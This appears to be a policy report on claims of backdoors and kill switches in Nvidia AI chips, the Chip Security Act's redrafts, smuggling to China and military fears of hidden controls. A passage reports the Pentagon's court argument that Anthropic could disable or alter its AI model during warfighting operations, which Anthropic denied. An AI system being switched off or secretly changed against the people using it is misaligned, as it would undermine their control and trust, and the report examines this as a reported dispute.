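Nvidia's commercial motive weakens its denial as evidence, since it would have denied having a backdoor whether or not one existed. But the same motive gave it a strong reason not to build one, because it could lose the Chinese market and customers elsewhere if the backdoor were discovered. That reasoning fails only if a government forced Nvidia to act against its own interests. Whether a kill switch would be a single point of failure does not depend on Nvidia's motive.

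Nvidia's record on smuggling has also hurt its credibility. Huang backed up his 2025 remark about diversion by saying that systems weighing nearly two tons would not fit in a backpack, Fortune reported. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) found that his answers to Congress in December 2026 lacked that certainty. Still, Nvidia knows far more about its own designs than about what resellers do, so a mistake about smuggling is weak evidence that it was wrong about backdoors.

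Another criticism is that the denial covers only secret functions. Reber's description of a kill switch assumes that the user does not know about it, so a company could disclose a remote disable function in its sales contract and still deny having a kill switch. The disclosure would not reassure a buyer who feared being cut off in a crisis. But Reber's use of Clipper, an openly announced control, suggests that he also objects to disclosed controls.

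Nvidia largely closed this gap in December 2025, when it told Reuters that its GPUs have no feature, disclosed or not, for disabling them remotely. The statement doesn't cover accidental security flaws or the server around the GPU, which an intruder might shut down through its management controller. It also applies only to the chips as they were then, with no promise that a future update won't add a remote-disable feature.

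### What changed in November 2026

Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as "opt-in" in December 2025, but it will soon be compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, which will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia announced the requirement the day before House investigators questioned Huang. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that called the wider compliance programme a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

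The requirement is compatible with Reber's rejection of hardware controls and kill switches, because Nvidia describes the software as read-only. It is harder to reconcile with his defence of optional software that the user controls, since a neocloud in Singapore will know about the software but will not be free to refuse it. Nvidia can still argue that the law should not impose such a requirement, because this one is the company's own, but the distinction makes little practical difference to that customer.

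The table shows the status of Nvidia's main 2025 statements as of early December 2026. "Stands" means that Nvidia has not withdrawn or contradicted the statement and no published evidence disproves it, which is a much lower standard than proof.

| Statement | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence of AI chip diversion | May 2025 | Does not stand; Huang now accepts that smuggling happens |
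| No backdoor gives anyone remote access or control | July 2025 | Stands |
| The chips have no kill switches or spyware | August 2025 | Stands |
| Chips should not have built-in kill switches or backdoors | August 2025 | Stands as company policy |
| Monitoring software is optional for the customer | August and December 2025 | No longer holds for neoclouds outside the United States |
| The GPUs have no hardware tracking technology | December 2025 | Stands as worded, but Nvidia's software can be used to verify location |
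| No feature lets Nvidia or a remote actor disable a GPU | December 2025 | Stands |

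## The case in Washington for checking where exported chips are

American supporters of location checks point to a gap in enforcement. The Commerce Department decides whether an advanced chip may leave the United States, but after that it mostly has to rely on the buyer to say where the chip is. The supporters want a routine check on every exported chip, and since May 2025 they have been trying to require one by law through the Chip Security Act.

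### How many chips reach China

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. A widely cited estimate for 2024 is between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The range is wide because smugglers falsify their paperwork, so researchers have to estimate the number from other evidence.

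The Financial Times investigation traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. If one chip and its share of the server cost about $50,000, that is 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year at the same pace. This rough estimate is well inside Grunewald and Fist's range, though the price is an assumption and the three months may not be typical.

In September 2026, CSET still called the volume unknown. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, argued that the most important task of that December's hearings was to find out how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies, and that Nvidia's chief executive "could not, or would not" provide the number.

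At the bottom of the range, a year's smuggling equals one of the largest single shipments that Grunewald has described. Near the top, it would rival the legal trade in H20s, which are weaker than the chips smugglers usually want. Nvidia reportedly ordered 300,000 of them for China in July 2025. Location checks are one of the few ways to measure smuggling, which gives supporters a good reply to sceptics who might say that Congress should resolve this uncertainty before legislating.

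### What a location check would add

The Bureau of Industry and Security can send an officer to a data centre, but it has few officers and little information about where to send them. If, for example, licensed chips sit at 200 sites abroad and the bureau can visit 20 of them a year, an operator can expect a visit about once a decade. But if a routine check shows that chips at five sites have stopped responding, officers can go to those five first. Some of the chips will turn out to be broken or unplugged, which is no evidence against the owner, but officers will have visited the sites where they were most likely to find a violation.

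Supporters in Congress put the military stakes first. In its summary of the Act, the House Select Committee on China linked it to a smuggling case and warned of chips reaching adversaries who fuel military aggression or target American service members. *Action Alert* (2026), sent by the advocacy group FDD Action the day before the House committee's vote, urged members to back the bill as a bipartisan national security measure.

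Supporters also argue that checks would allow more exports. The original House bill includes a finding that the mechanisms could allow more partner countries to receive "streamlined and larger shipments" of advanced hardware. They reason that Washington refuses or delays some sales to places like Malaysia because it cannot tell an honest buyer from a front for a Chinese one. A Malaysian buyer who can show every month that the chips are still in Johor is a smaller risk, so the Commerce Department can approve its order faster or approve a larger one.

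This argument became more relevant in November 2026, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences for AI chip exports to five high-risk countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. But the bill does not promise buyers anything in return for accepting checks. The Commerce Secretary only has to send Congress any recommendations for loosening the rules on chips that carry the mechanisms. A data centre operator in Malaysia would have to accept the check without knowing whether licensing would later become easier.

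The scheme would cost the government little to run. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates spending at about $12 million through 2031, provided that Congress appropriates the money. The checks may also be technically feasible. In an interview reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalled the reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The remark is second-hand, from a politician with a stake in the bill, and it addresses only whether Nvidia could build the checks, not whether they would catch smugglers.

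### The bills of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill, S. 1705, on 8 May 2025. A week later Congressman Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 3447 in the House with seven co-sponsors from both parties, including Foster and John Moolenaar. The two bills are nearly identical.

Both bills would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The Secretary could have required only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act became law, so chipmakers would not have had to develop new ones. The bills defined covered products by their export classification numbers, the codes the government uses to sort controlled goods. The main numbers were 3A090, for advanced AI chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them.

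Anyone with an export licence would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The Secretary could keep a register of every exported chip, with its location and current user.

The passage that most alarmed critics came next. Within a year, Commerce had to study further mechanisms. The bills named three kinds, and left room for any other method that the Secretary thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use:

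- ways to prevent anyone from tampering with, disabling or otherwise manipulating a chip;
- "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing;
- ways to "modify the functionality" of chips that someone had acquired illegally, which could mean slowing them down or shutting them off.

If the Secretary found any of these appropriate, the bills required Commerce to impose them on exported chips within two years. The acceptable reasons included any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary thought fit, and neither bill prohibited kill switches.

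The Senate bill also required the Commerce Secretary to coordinate with the Secretary of Defense on these studies, while the House bill gave the Pentagon no role. A foreign buyer could reasonably have found the Senate version more worrying, because it brought the American military into decisions about what functions commercial chips should carry.

### What the House committee changed

The sponsors soon began to soften the text. A draft that the U.S. House published in July 2025 listed on-site audits among the acceptable mechanisms, so a chip might not need a location function. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0, according to the House's record. Three months later Huizenga offered a closely related text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

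| | Bills of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Advanced AI chips and computers, by export classification | Similar classifications, but only products designed or marketed for data centres |
| What the check must establish | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Accepted methods | Mechanisms fitted to the product that verify its location | On-site audits, company attestations, ping-based checks, or others that Commerce accepts |
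| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a check cannot rule out diversion |
| Further mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must impose those it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce may impose those it finds appropriate |
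| Defense Secretary | Coordinates on the studies in the Senate bill; no role in the House bill | Commerce must consult the Defense Secretary on the requirement, the studies and any waiver |
| Kill switches and geofencing | No clause | Nothing directs Commerce to require them |

The biggest change in the 2026 text is that the government has to learn only whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, whereas the 2025 bills would have told it where each chip was. A destination of concern is a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names. If a Singapore company moved its chips to Thailand, the 2025 reporting duty would apply, but the 2026 text might not treat the move as a problem.

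The methods differ greatly in how much they require of the chip. An inspector who counts serial numbers needs nothing from it. An attestation, in this case, is a statement by a company, unlike the signed statements that chips produce. The company must be headquartered in the United States or otherwise trusted by Commerce. It must confirm that it can account for all its chips and show that it keeps continuous control over them, including their repair and disposal. A large American cloud company could probably comply this way without ever switching on a location function. Ping-based checks would apply mainly to less trusted buyers, since Commerce may vary the method by region and by company.

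The requirement covers exports to every foreign country, including licensed sales to China. For the Chinese regulators who summoned Nvidia, the Act would therefore turn a proposal into a condition of sale, although Commerce could use audits to meet the requirement in China.

The requirement would not cover most chips already abroad, because it begins when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a country. A data centre that bought its chips in 2025 and keeps them would have no obligation. Powerful graphics cards sold for gaming are also exempt. The amendment also contains a narrow waiver. To use it, the Secretary would have to find that the checks burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that existing powers had not dealt with competing foreign chips, and then give Congress 30 days' notice with figures.

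The committee made the bill stricter in one respect. The 2025 bills required a report only when a company came across credible information. The committee's version, which Rehman (2026) quotes at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, required one whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after reasonable time for repairs. A smuggler's best tactic is to unplug the chip and say nothing, but under that rule the lack of a response would itself have led to a report. The June amendment weakened the rule by saying that the final regulations "may include" the reporting duty, where the committee had written that they must.

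Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal training, thinks the new version is too slow and too easy to cheat. The audits are "periodic", and an operator who knows the date can bring chips back or hide evidence before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors also make short-notice visits for this reason. Rehman also wants the chip register to be compulsory. These criticisms of the text are fair, though Commerce could make the audits harder to cheat by ordering surprise ones, which the wording does not prevent.

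The bill's deadlines are long for a fast-moving industry. If the president signs it in late December 2026, Commerce must report to Congress by about July 2027, propose rules by September and have the requirement in force by December. The study of further mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and Commerce would then have two more years to impose any of them. Nvidia will have replaced its current chips by then, probably more than once.

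### What the kill-switch clause does

The supporters' page, *The Chip Security Act*, wrongly says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Under the June wording, nothing in the section may be "construed to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch or geofencing. Since "direct" means "oblige", the section does not force Commerce to require a kill switch, but the clause leaves open whether Commerce may require one. A prohibition would need wording such as "the Secretary may not require".

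The difference matters because the same text lets the Secretary impose "enhanced" mechanisms after the two-year study, which must cover methods for preventing unauthorised use of chips. A future Secretary could argue that a function that stops stolen chips from working is one such method. Opponents would cite the clause as evidence that Congress did not intend this, and a court might well agree. Another line in the same list preserves all of Commerce's other export-control powers. These include attaching conditions to individual licences, so an administration that wanted to require remote disabling on some exports might not need the Chip Security Act.

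The clause has the same gap for hardware. Commerce does not have to mandate a location check that requires physical changes to a chip, but the text does not prevent a chipmaker from adding one or a later Congress from requiring one.

Even so, the clause has some value to a buyer because it records that the sponsors did not want the function. The rewrite also dropped workload verification and the "modify the functionality" wording from the list of things Commerce has to study. A buyer who wanted a guarantee would still have to ask Congress for a ban.

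### Into the defence bill

Few stand-alone bills get through Congress, so sponsors try to attach theirs to a larger one. They favour the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and spending limits for the armed forces, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In August 2025, Huizenga drafted the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) to attach the Chip Security Act to that year's version, but the amendment did not become law. According to Faisal, Nvidia, with White House support, got a different chip measure removed from the same bill.

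The second attempt has gone much further. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) noted that by mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill for fiscal 2027. Leaders of the two chambers then agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two companion measures. The AI Overwatch Act contains the ban on Blackwell sales to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make advanced chips.

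The measures lacked only the agreement of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He had never before signalled support for them, according to the Politico report quoted by Political Wire, but on 3 December 2026 he signed off on all three. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also backs them. She said the tracking measure means that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", though under its text Commerce could accept a company's inventory instead of a tag.

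As of 5 December 2026 the Act is not law. Faisal reported on 4 December that negotiators expected to release the defence package within days, and McGuire thinks Congress will probably pass all three measures by the end of the year. Both chambers still have to vote and the president has to sign. The negotiators may also have changed the wording since June, and small changes can matter, as when "includes" became "may include".

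Part of the pressure came from a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. McGuire, citing the *New York Times*, writes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singapore owner took over and three weeks after Washington barred chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. According to Mollman, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. House investigators questioned Jensen Huang for more than 11 hours on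 1 December. Two days later he told senators that he had probably learned of possible smuggling around 2025 and had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Scott asked at the hearing whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he failed to appear on 17 December.

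The Megaspeed case only partly supports location checks. They would have helped find any Megaspeed chips shipped on to China, but would not have detected Chinese customers renting chips that stayed in Southeast Asia.

### Foster's licence to operate

Some supporters want to disable smuggled chips as well as find them. The most developed idea in Congress is Foster's plan for chips that will not start up without a valid export licence.

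A scheme of this kind could work much like software activation:

1. The maker puts a public number in the chip's firmware that the chip can use to recognise genuine licences.
2. A licensing body, which might be the maker or a government office, approves a buyer and signs a short digital file for each chip. The file names the chip's serial number and perhaps an expiry date.
3. The buyer loads the file onto the server. The firmware checks the signature, the serial number and the date, and lets the chip run.
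4. If the file is missing, forged or out of date, the chip stays off or runs slowly.

A permanent licence gives the licensing body power over a chip only when the chip is first activated. This would stop a thief who stole chips from a warehouse before activation, but not a shell company that obtained its licences honestly and then shipped the working servers to Shenzhen. To stop the shell company, the licence has to expire and the owner has to keep renewing it. The licensing body could then disable the chip by declining to renew.

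An expiring licence would be a much stronger tool than a location check. Officials who learn that a chip is in China cannot retrieve it, but a chip whose licence was not renewed would stop working. Disconnecting the server from the internet would not help the owner, because the chip would still need a new licence file. Because it can disable a chip in this way, an expiring licence meets the broad definition of a kill switch, even if the sales contract discloses it. The body that signed the licences would also hold a secret key that others would have reason to steal, and a failure or political dispute there could disable chips belonging to customers who had broken no rule.

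H.R. 3447, which Foster co-sponsored in May 2025, contained no such requirement. Its closest provision was the study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicit chips, and that wording was gone by June 2026. Foster's plan therefore remains one congressman's proposal and is not in the text that Congress is about to consider.

### Does one requirement lead to the next?

Opponents fear that location checks are the first step toward control over how foreigners use their chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy based its warning on the 2025 version of the bill, which laid out the steps toward such control and a timetable for them.

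The 2026 text is different. Its supporters answer that they too want chips with no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and they point to the clause. They overstate what the clause does, but they could make a better argument by using the bill's history as evidence that one requirement does not naturally lead to harsher ones. Over 13 months of lobbying and redrafting, the sponsors moved away from control at nearly every point. They added audits as an alternative, dropped the two most intrusive subjects from the study, turned an obligation to impose new mechanisms into an option, and added the clause.

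That history covers only the period before anyone has run a check, and pressure to go further is likely to come afterward. Suppose that in 2028 Commerce reports that 50,000 chips have stopped responding to location checks and are probably in China. It can prosecute the exporter and refuse further licences, but the chips will keep working for their new owners. Some members of Congress will ask why the chips should keep working, and a supporter of Foster's plan will propose it as the remedy. Even a location check that works well could create this pressure, because it would show how many chips have been lost, which nobody can currently count.

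Moving from ping-based checks to a licensing scheme would also take less technical work by then. Both need chips that can prove their identity, firmware that smugglers cannot easily alter, and a service that keeps track of which chip belongs where. Nvidia is already building part of this system for its own compliance programme, Fleet Intelligence, so rejecting the Act would not remove it. A maker would still have to write the function that stops a chip from running, and customers would have to install it. They would know what they were installing if the maker disclosed it.

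Commerce's choice of method therefore matters more to a worried buyer than the passage of the Act does. Audits and inventories add no new function to the chip, so a later law would have nothing to extend. If Commerce instead requires ping-based checks, the government would need only one more rule and one firmware update to impose something much stronger. Foreign buyers will not know which method Commerce has chosen until it writes its regulations, which could take until December 2027.

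## Why a military buyer fears a control it cannot see

Less than three weeks before Chinese officials summoned Nvidia, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that neither the Chinese nor the American military would build on the other country's technology. "They simply can't rely on it," he told CNN (2025) in an interview broadcast on 13 July, because it "could be, of course, limited at any time." Fareed Zakaria had asked him whether selling the best American chips to China would let its military build better weapons. Huang added that China already had plenty of computing capacity and did not need American chips for its military.

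Huang's word "limited" is vague, but he most likely meant that Washington could cut off supplies, as it had done with the H20 in April. He did not mention a kill switch. Unlike a remote disable, a sales ban leaves installed chips running. Huang was also trying to persuade Americans to allow the sales, and his argument works only if Chinese officers distrust American chips. Within weeks, Nvidia was telling Beijing that it had no reason for distrust. By December 2026, CBS News noted, he no longer offered his earlier assurance that China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons. Armies' purchases are better evidence than his prediction, but his reasoning is sound enough to take seriously.

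A military planner can distrust a chip without having found anything wrong with it. An enemy that could secretly disable the chip would wait for a war to do so, because the first use would reveal the control. The planner would therefore see years of trouble-free service whether or not the control existed. The seller's government may be able to force the seller to cooperate and keep quiet about it. If the control exists, it could stop every chip at once, on a day the enemy chooses. A domestic chip may be slower or more expensive, but the planner knows about those drawbacks in advance.

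The same reasoning applies to almost every foreign part in an arsenal. No military can make everything at home, so planners have to decide where a hidden control would do the most damage.

### The Pentagon's own search for kill switches

American officials had the same fear long before the dispute over the H20. In December 2007 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, released details of a three-year programme called Trust in Integrated Circuits. Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008) reported that the agency was worried about malicious code that could make chips stop working or do things their users did not intend. DARPA's Dean Collins said in *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008) that overseas factories made most of the chips in complex military systems, and that the United States had no comprehensive programme to certify that they were clean. The military also had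 little influence over the industry because it bought only about 1 percent of the world's chips, according to Newswise's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*.

In DARPA's programme, one government team produced test chips and another, led by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, played the attacker. Contractors then had to find the attacker's changes. According to DARPA's web page *TRUST*, the agency scored each method by how often it caught a change and how often it wrongly flagged a good chip. In each of three one-year phases, contractors had to examine more transistors in less time and make fewer mistakes. They did not have to work out what a change was for, because DARPA treated any departure from the original design as suspicious.

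That approach needs an original design to compare with the chip. The Pentagon has one when it orders a custom chip, but a foreign buyer of an H20 does not. The U.S. government's own policy on trusted suppliers covered custom chips but not parts bought off the shelf, according to a participant at a meeting described by the National Academies.

*The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008), an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, brought the subject to a wider audience. It began with Israel's air raid on a suspected nuclear site in Syria in September 2007. A supposedly modern Syrian radar had given no warning, and bloggers guessed that someone had sent a code to a backdoor in its processors. An American defence contractor told the magazine anonymously that a European chipmaker had built a remote kill switch into its processors. The French supposedly wanted to be able to disable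 military equipment that fell into hostile hands. The magazine could not confirm the contractor's claim, and the Syrian explanation was speculation. Both accounts are evidence of what people in the defence industry found believable, but they do not show that working kill switches existed.

Schneier (2008) observed in *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch* that the Pentagon wanted kill switches on airplanes but worried about enemies installing them too.

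An ordinary defect can look much like sabotage. Popular Science's *Hacked Hardware Could Cause The Next Big Security Breach* describes a faulty filter intended for a Navy SH-60 helicopter that would have compromised its ability to fire Hellfire missiles had it been installed. The manufacturer, Raytheon, and a Senate committee had to trace the filter's transistors through five companies to reach their source in China. An investigation then showed that the flaws were an honest production error, but nobody would have had time to find that out during a war.

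In 2026 the Pentagon applied similar reasoning to an American company's software. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop its contractual bans on using the model for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. The government warned in a court filing that Anthropic could disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour "before or during ongoing warfighting operations", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch and could not see what the military did with a deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

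Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that the company "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to deployed models, which left the government relying on a lack of "trust". The judge concluded that officials had wanted to punish a critic and did not really fear sabotage.

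In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. The majority worried about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

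The judges disagreed about the Pentagon's motives, so the case is weak evidence of what Pentagon planners actually feared. But the appeals court's reasoning would also apply to chips. The court held that the lack of a remote switch did not settle the matter, because the supplier shapes the model's behaviour in every new version. A chipmaker has a similar opportunity to shape a chip's behaviour each time it signs new firmware.

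### A chip that stops, leaks or makes mistakes

A hidden function could stop a military's chip, give away the location of a secret site, or make the chip's results worse without any obvious sign while it keeps running. *Nowhere to hide*, a magazine article on hardware attacks, calls an attack "overt" if it causes an obvious failure, and gives the kill switch as the best example. Location leaks and unnoticed errors are covert, so the owner may go on trusting the chip for years.

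The danger depends on where the chip is. The judgments in this table are inferences from what each kind of equipment does.

| | The chip stops | The chip gives away its location | The chip's results quietly get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Delays training and analysis; serious if forces in the field need its answers at once | Often minor, since satellites can see large buildings and power lines; serious for a hidden site | Serious, because errors in a model can spread to every unit that uses it |
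| Command post | Serious in battle, though staff can fall back on radios and maps | The worst harm, because the enemy may attack the post | Serious, because commanders may act on bad advice |
| Drone | Ends the mission; if every drone stops, ends the attack | Usually minor in flight; serious if it exposes the crew or launch site | Serious, because the drone may hit the wrong target |

A command post survives partly by staying hidden, so it has the most to lose if a chip leaks its location. A hidden function might locate the post precisely enough for an enemy to target it, for example by reporting the names of nearby networks. A timing check that shows only which country the chip is in would not be precise enough for that.

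A hardware leak can last a long time. In an operation that began in the late 1970s, Soviet agents bugged 16 IBM typewriters in American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad to transmit every keystroke. The Americans found out only because another country's intelligence service told them.

Drones usually carry much smaller chips than the data-centre products that the Chip Security Act would cover. But a data centre may have trained the model that a drone uses to recognise targets, so a fault there could still affect the drone.

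Quiet errors are the hardest harm for an owner to notice, but they are also hard for an attacker to cause. The numbers a chip processes aren't labeled as belonging to a weather forecast or a missile. If a hidden function corrupted everything, the owner could find it by running the same calculation on another company's chip. Collins suggested a similar comparison for chip-design software, using tools from different vendors. Slowing every chip by a few percent would be simpler for the attacker, and the owner might blame the software, but it would do far less damage.

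### Losing 100 chips or losing all of them

A planner usually worries most about all the chips stopping at once. In a hypothetical case, a military has 10,000 AI chips and needs 9,000 of them for an operation.

In the first case, each chip has a 1% chance of failing on the day, regardless of what happens to the others. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01, or 100 chips. The standard deviation, which measures how far the loss typically falls from that figure, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 chips. The military will almost certainly lose between 70 and 130 chips, so it will still have far more working chips than it needs.

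In the second case, there is a 1% chance that one cause stops all 10,000 chips and a 99% chance that nothing fails. The expected loss is again 100 chips (0.01 × 10,000), but there is a 1% chance that the operation ends.

A commander has to treat the two cases differently, even if someone budgeting only for replacements might treat them alike. An operation that needs 9,000 chips carries on as normal after losing 1% of the chips it has, but it may fail completely once fewer than 9,000 are working. Two hundred spare chips would easily cover the first case, but in the second, even 10,000 spares from the same maker might stop along with the rest.

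A hidden control is worse than an ordinary fault of equal probability because the enemy chooses when to use it. Suppose a planner sees a 2% chance that a control exists and a 50% chance that the enemy would use it in a war if it does. The combined risk is 1%, but the failure could coincide with jamming and missile strikes. From a year of operation, the planner can learn a great deal about how often individual chips break, but almost nothing about a control that the enemy is saving.

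Buying from two makers helps only some operations. Suppose the military buys 5,000 chips from each maker instead of 10,000 from one, and each maker's chips have an independent 1% chance of all failing together. The chance of losing every chip falls from 1% to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, but the chance of losing at least half rises from 1% to about 2%. An operation that can run on 5,000 chips is much safer, while one that needs 9,000 is about twice as likely to fail.

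The weak point in the planner's argument is the 1% chance that a hidden control exists, because nobody can measure it. If the chance is actually one in a million, a power cut or a faulty software update is much more likely to knock out every chip. Using the control would also harm the country behind it, because customers everywhere would stop trusting the maker. An enemy might accept that harm in a major war but probably not in a border skirmish. The planner's fear is therefore most reasonable where a single failure could decide the outcome of a war.

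### Decision aids in nuclear command

Nuclear command is the clearest example. Leaders may have half an hour or less between the first warning of a missile attack and impact. A decision aid could combine satellite and radar data, estimate whether the attack was real and list possible responses. A person would still make the decision, but might depend heavily on what the aid showed.

No recorded case shows how doubt about the aid would affect a crisis, so the effects described here are inferences. If leaders believed that their rival could shut down the aid at the start of a war, they might feel pressure to decide while it still worked. They might also authorise commanders in advance to launch if they lost contact with headquarters. Both responses would leave less time to discover a false alarm.

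An accidental failure could be dangerous too. If a faulty update stopped every chip behind the aid during a crisis, leaders might mistake the failure for the start of an attack. The rival could truthfully deny responsibility, but it would also deny it if it were guilty. Leaders could make this mistake even if no kill switch had ever existed, as long as they believed one did.

But doubt could also make leaders more careful. They might stop relying on the aid and go back to direct radar readings and human analysts, which could be safer than trusting a machine too much. That works only if people have kept practising the older procedures, so doubt is most dangerous in a military that depends on the aid and has let those procedures lapse.

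Published work supports the first part of this concern, that an enemy could compromise the equipment. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues that digital technology has made the US military both extraordinarily capable and extraordinarily vulnerable. It quotes a 2013 warning from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that "it is not possible to defend with confidence" against the most sophisticated cyberattacks, including those through the supply chain, using the technology of the time. The board wanted the Pentagon to protect nuclear command and communications first, and warned that commanders who lost trust in their systems would find it hard to regain. *Nowhere to hide* quotes John Villasenor, an engineering professor at UCLA, who argued that someone with the skills, access and motive was bound to compromise a chip design eventually.

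None of these analyses shows that doubt about a decision aid would push leaders toward launching nuclear weapons. The board wrote about military computer systems in general, years before today's AI models, and it still expected nuclear deterrence to remain viable.

### What isolation costs

A military can remove most of the remote threat by keeping its chips behind an air gap. The air gap has to include the servers' management controllers too. Commands sent over the internet then cannot reach the chips, and the chips cannot transmit their location to anyone outside.

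An air gap leaves some routes open. Staff still have to bring in data and software, and in 2008 an infected flash drive carried malicious code into the Pentagon's classified networks. A hidden function could also run on a timer or respond to a pattern in ordinary data. That made the rumour about the Syrian radar believable, since a radar has to receive outside signals even if it has no internet connection. An air gap also doesn't protect against the kind of expiring licence that Bill Foster's scheme could use.

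An air gap is more practical for a data centre than for equipment in battle. A data centre that trains models can take in data on checked disks and can often tolerate the delay, although it needs more staff and cannot rent extra capacity from a cloud company during a crisis. A command post needs live reports from its units, and a drone may need instructions from its crew, so full isolation would defeat much of their purpose.

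Freezing the firmware means testing one version and refusing all later ones. This prevents the maker from adding a remote-disable function after the sale, which was one of the Chinese buyers' worries, but it doesn't remove anything already hidden in the tested version. It also blocks security fixes. An air gap makes any unrepaired flaws harder to exploit, so the two measures work better together. The military gives up new features and may be unable to run newer AI software. The appeals court in the Anthropic case considered a similar drawback unacceptable for AI models. It said the Pentagon could not use systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

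With both measures in place, an attacker would need a function that someone had planted before the military froze the firmware and that worked without a network. Whoever planted it would have had to plan years ahead, probably without knowing where the chip would end up. This is a much smaller threat than a switch that an official in another country can use at will, but a nuclear planner might still consider it too large.

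Spare chips protect against ordinary breakdowns and against the sales ban that Huang probably had in mind. Assuming a chip and its share of a server cost $50,000, a reserve of 1,000 would cost $50 million and start becoming outdated within a few years. Spares from the same maker could contain the same hidden function. Buying them from another maker would avoid that problem, but the military would have to adapt its software to the second chip and keep testing it on both.

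## Whether chips now on sale could be disabled from a distance

Nvidia's manuals and a few independent studies describe no function that lets Nvidia switch off an ordinary AI chip over the internet, though they describe most of the parts someone would need to build one. Two existing features, the licence system for virtual GPUs and the server's management controller, come close to a remote disable in particular settings. These sources cover only known features, and nobody can measure the chance that a chip contains a hidden control.

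Anyone who wants to disable a chip from a distance needs four things:

- A path by which the command reaches the chip. A data-centre GPU has no radio or internet connection of its own, so everything arrives through the server around it.
- A key that makes the chip accept the command, such as a signature or a password.
- An effect, such as refusing to start or running slowly.
- Persistence, so that the effect survives when the owner restarts the machine or reinstalls its software. Without it, the owner may lose only an hour's work.

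An expiry date can take the place of the path, because nobody has to send a message on the day.

### How the chip checks its firmware

The most detailed outside account of Nvidia's security hardware comes from Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They work at IBM Research and Ohio State University, and they studied the H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H20. Nvidia publishes only outlines of the design. The researchers therefore watched the messages between Nvidia's software and the chip, read the parts of the driver that Nvidia has published, and compared both with its patents. An H100 starts up roughly as follows:

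1. A small security processor inside the chip runs its first instructions from permanent memory that nobody can rewrite. These instructions check the processor's own firmware. Some servers have a separate security controller that checks it as well.
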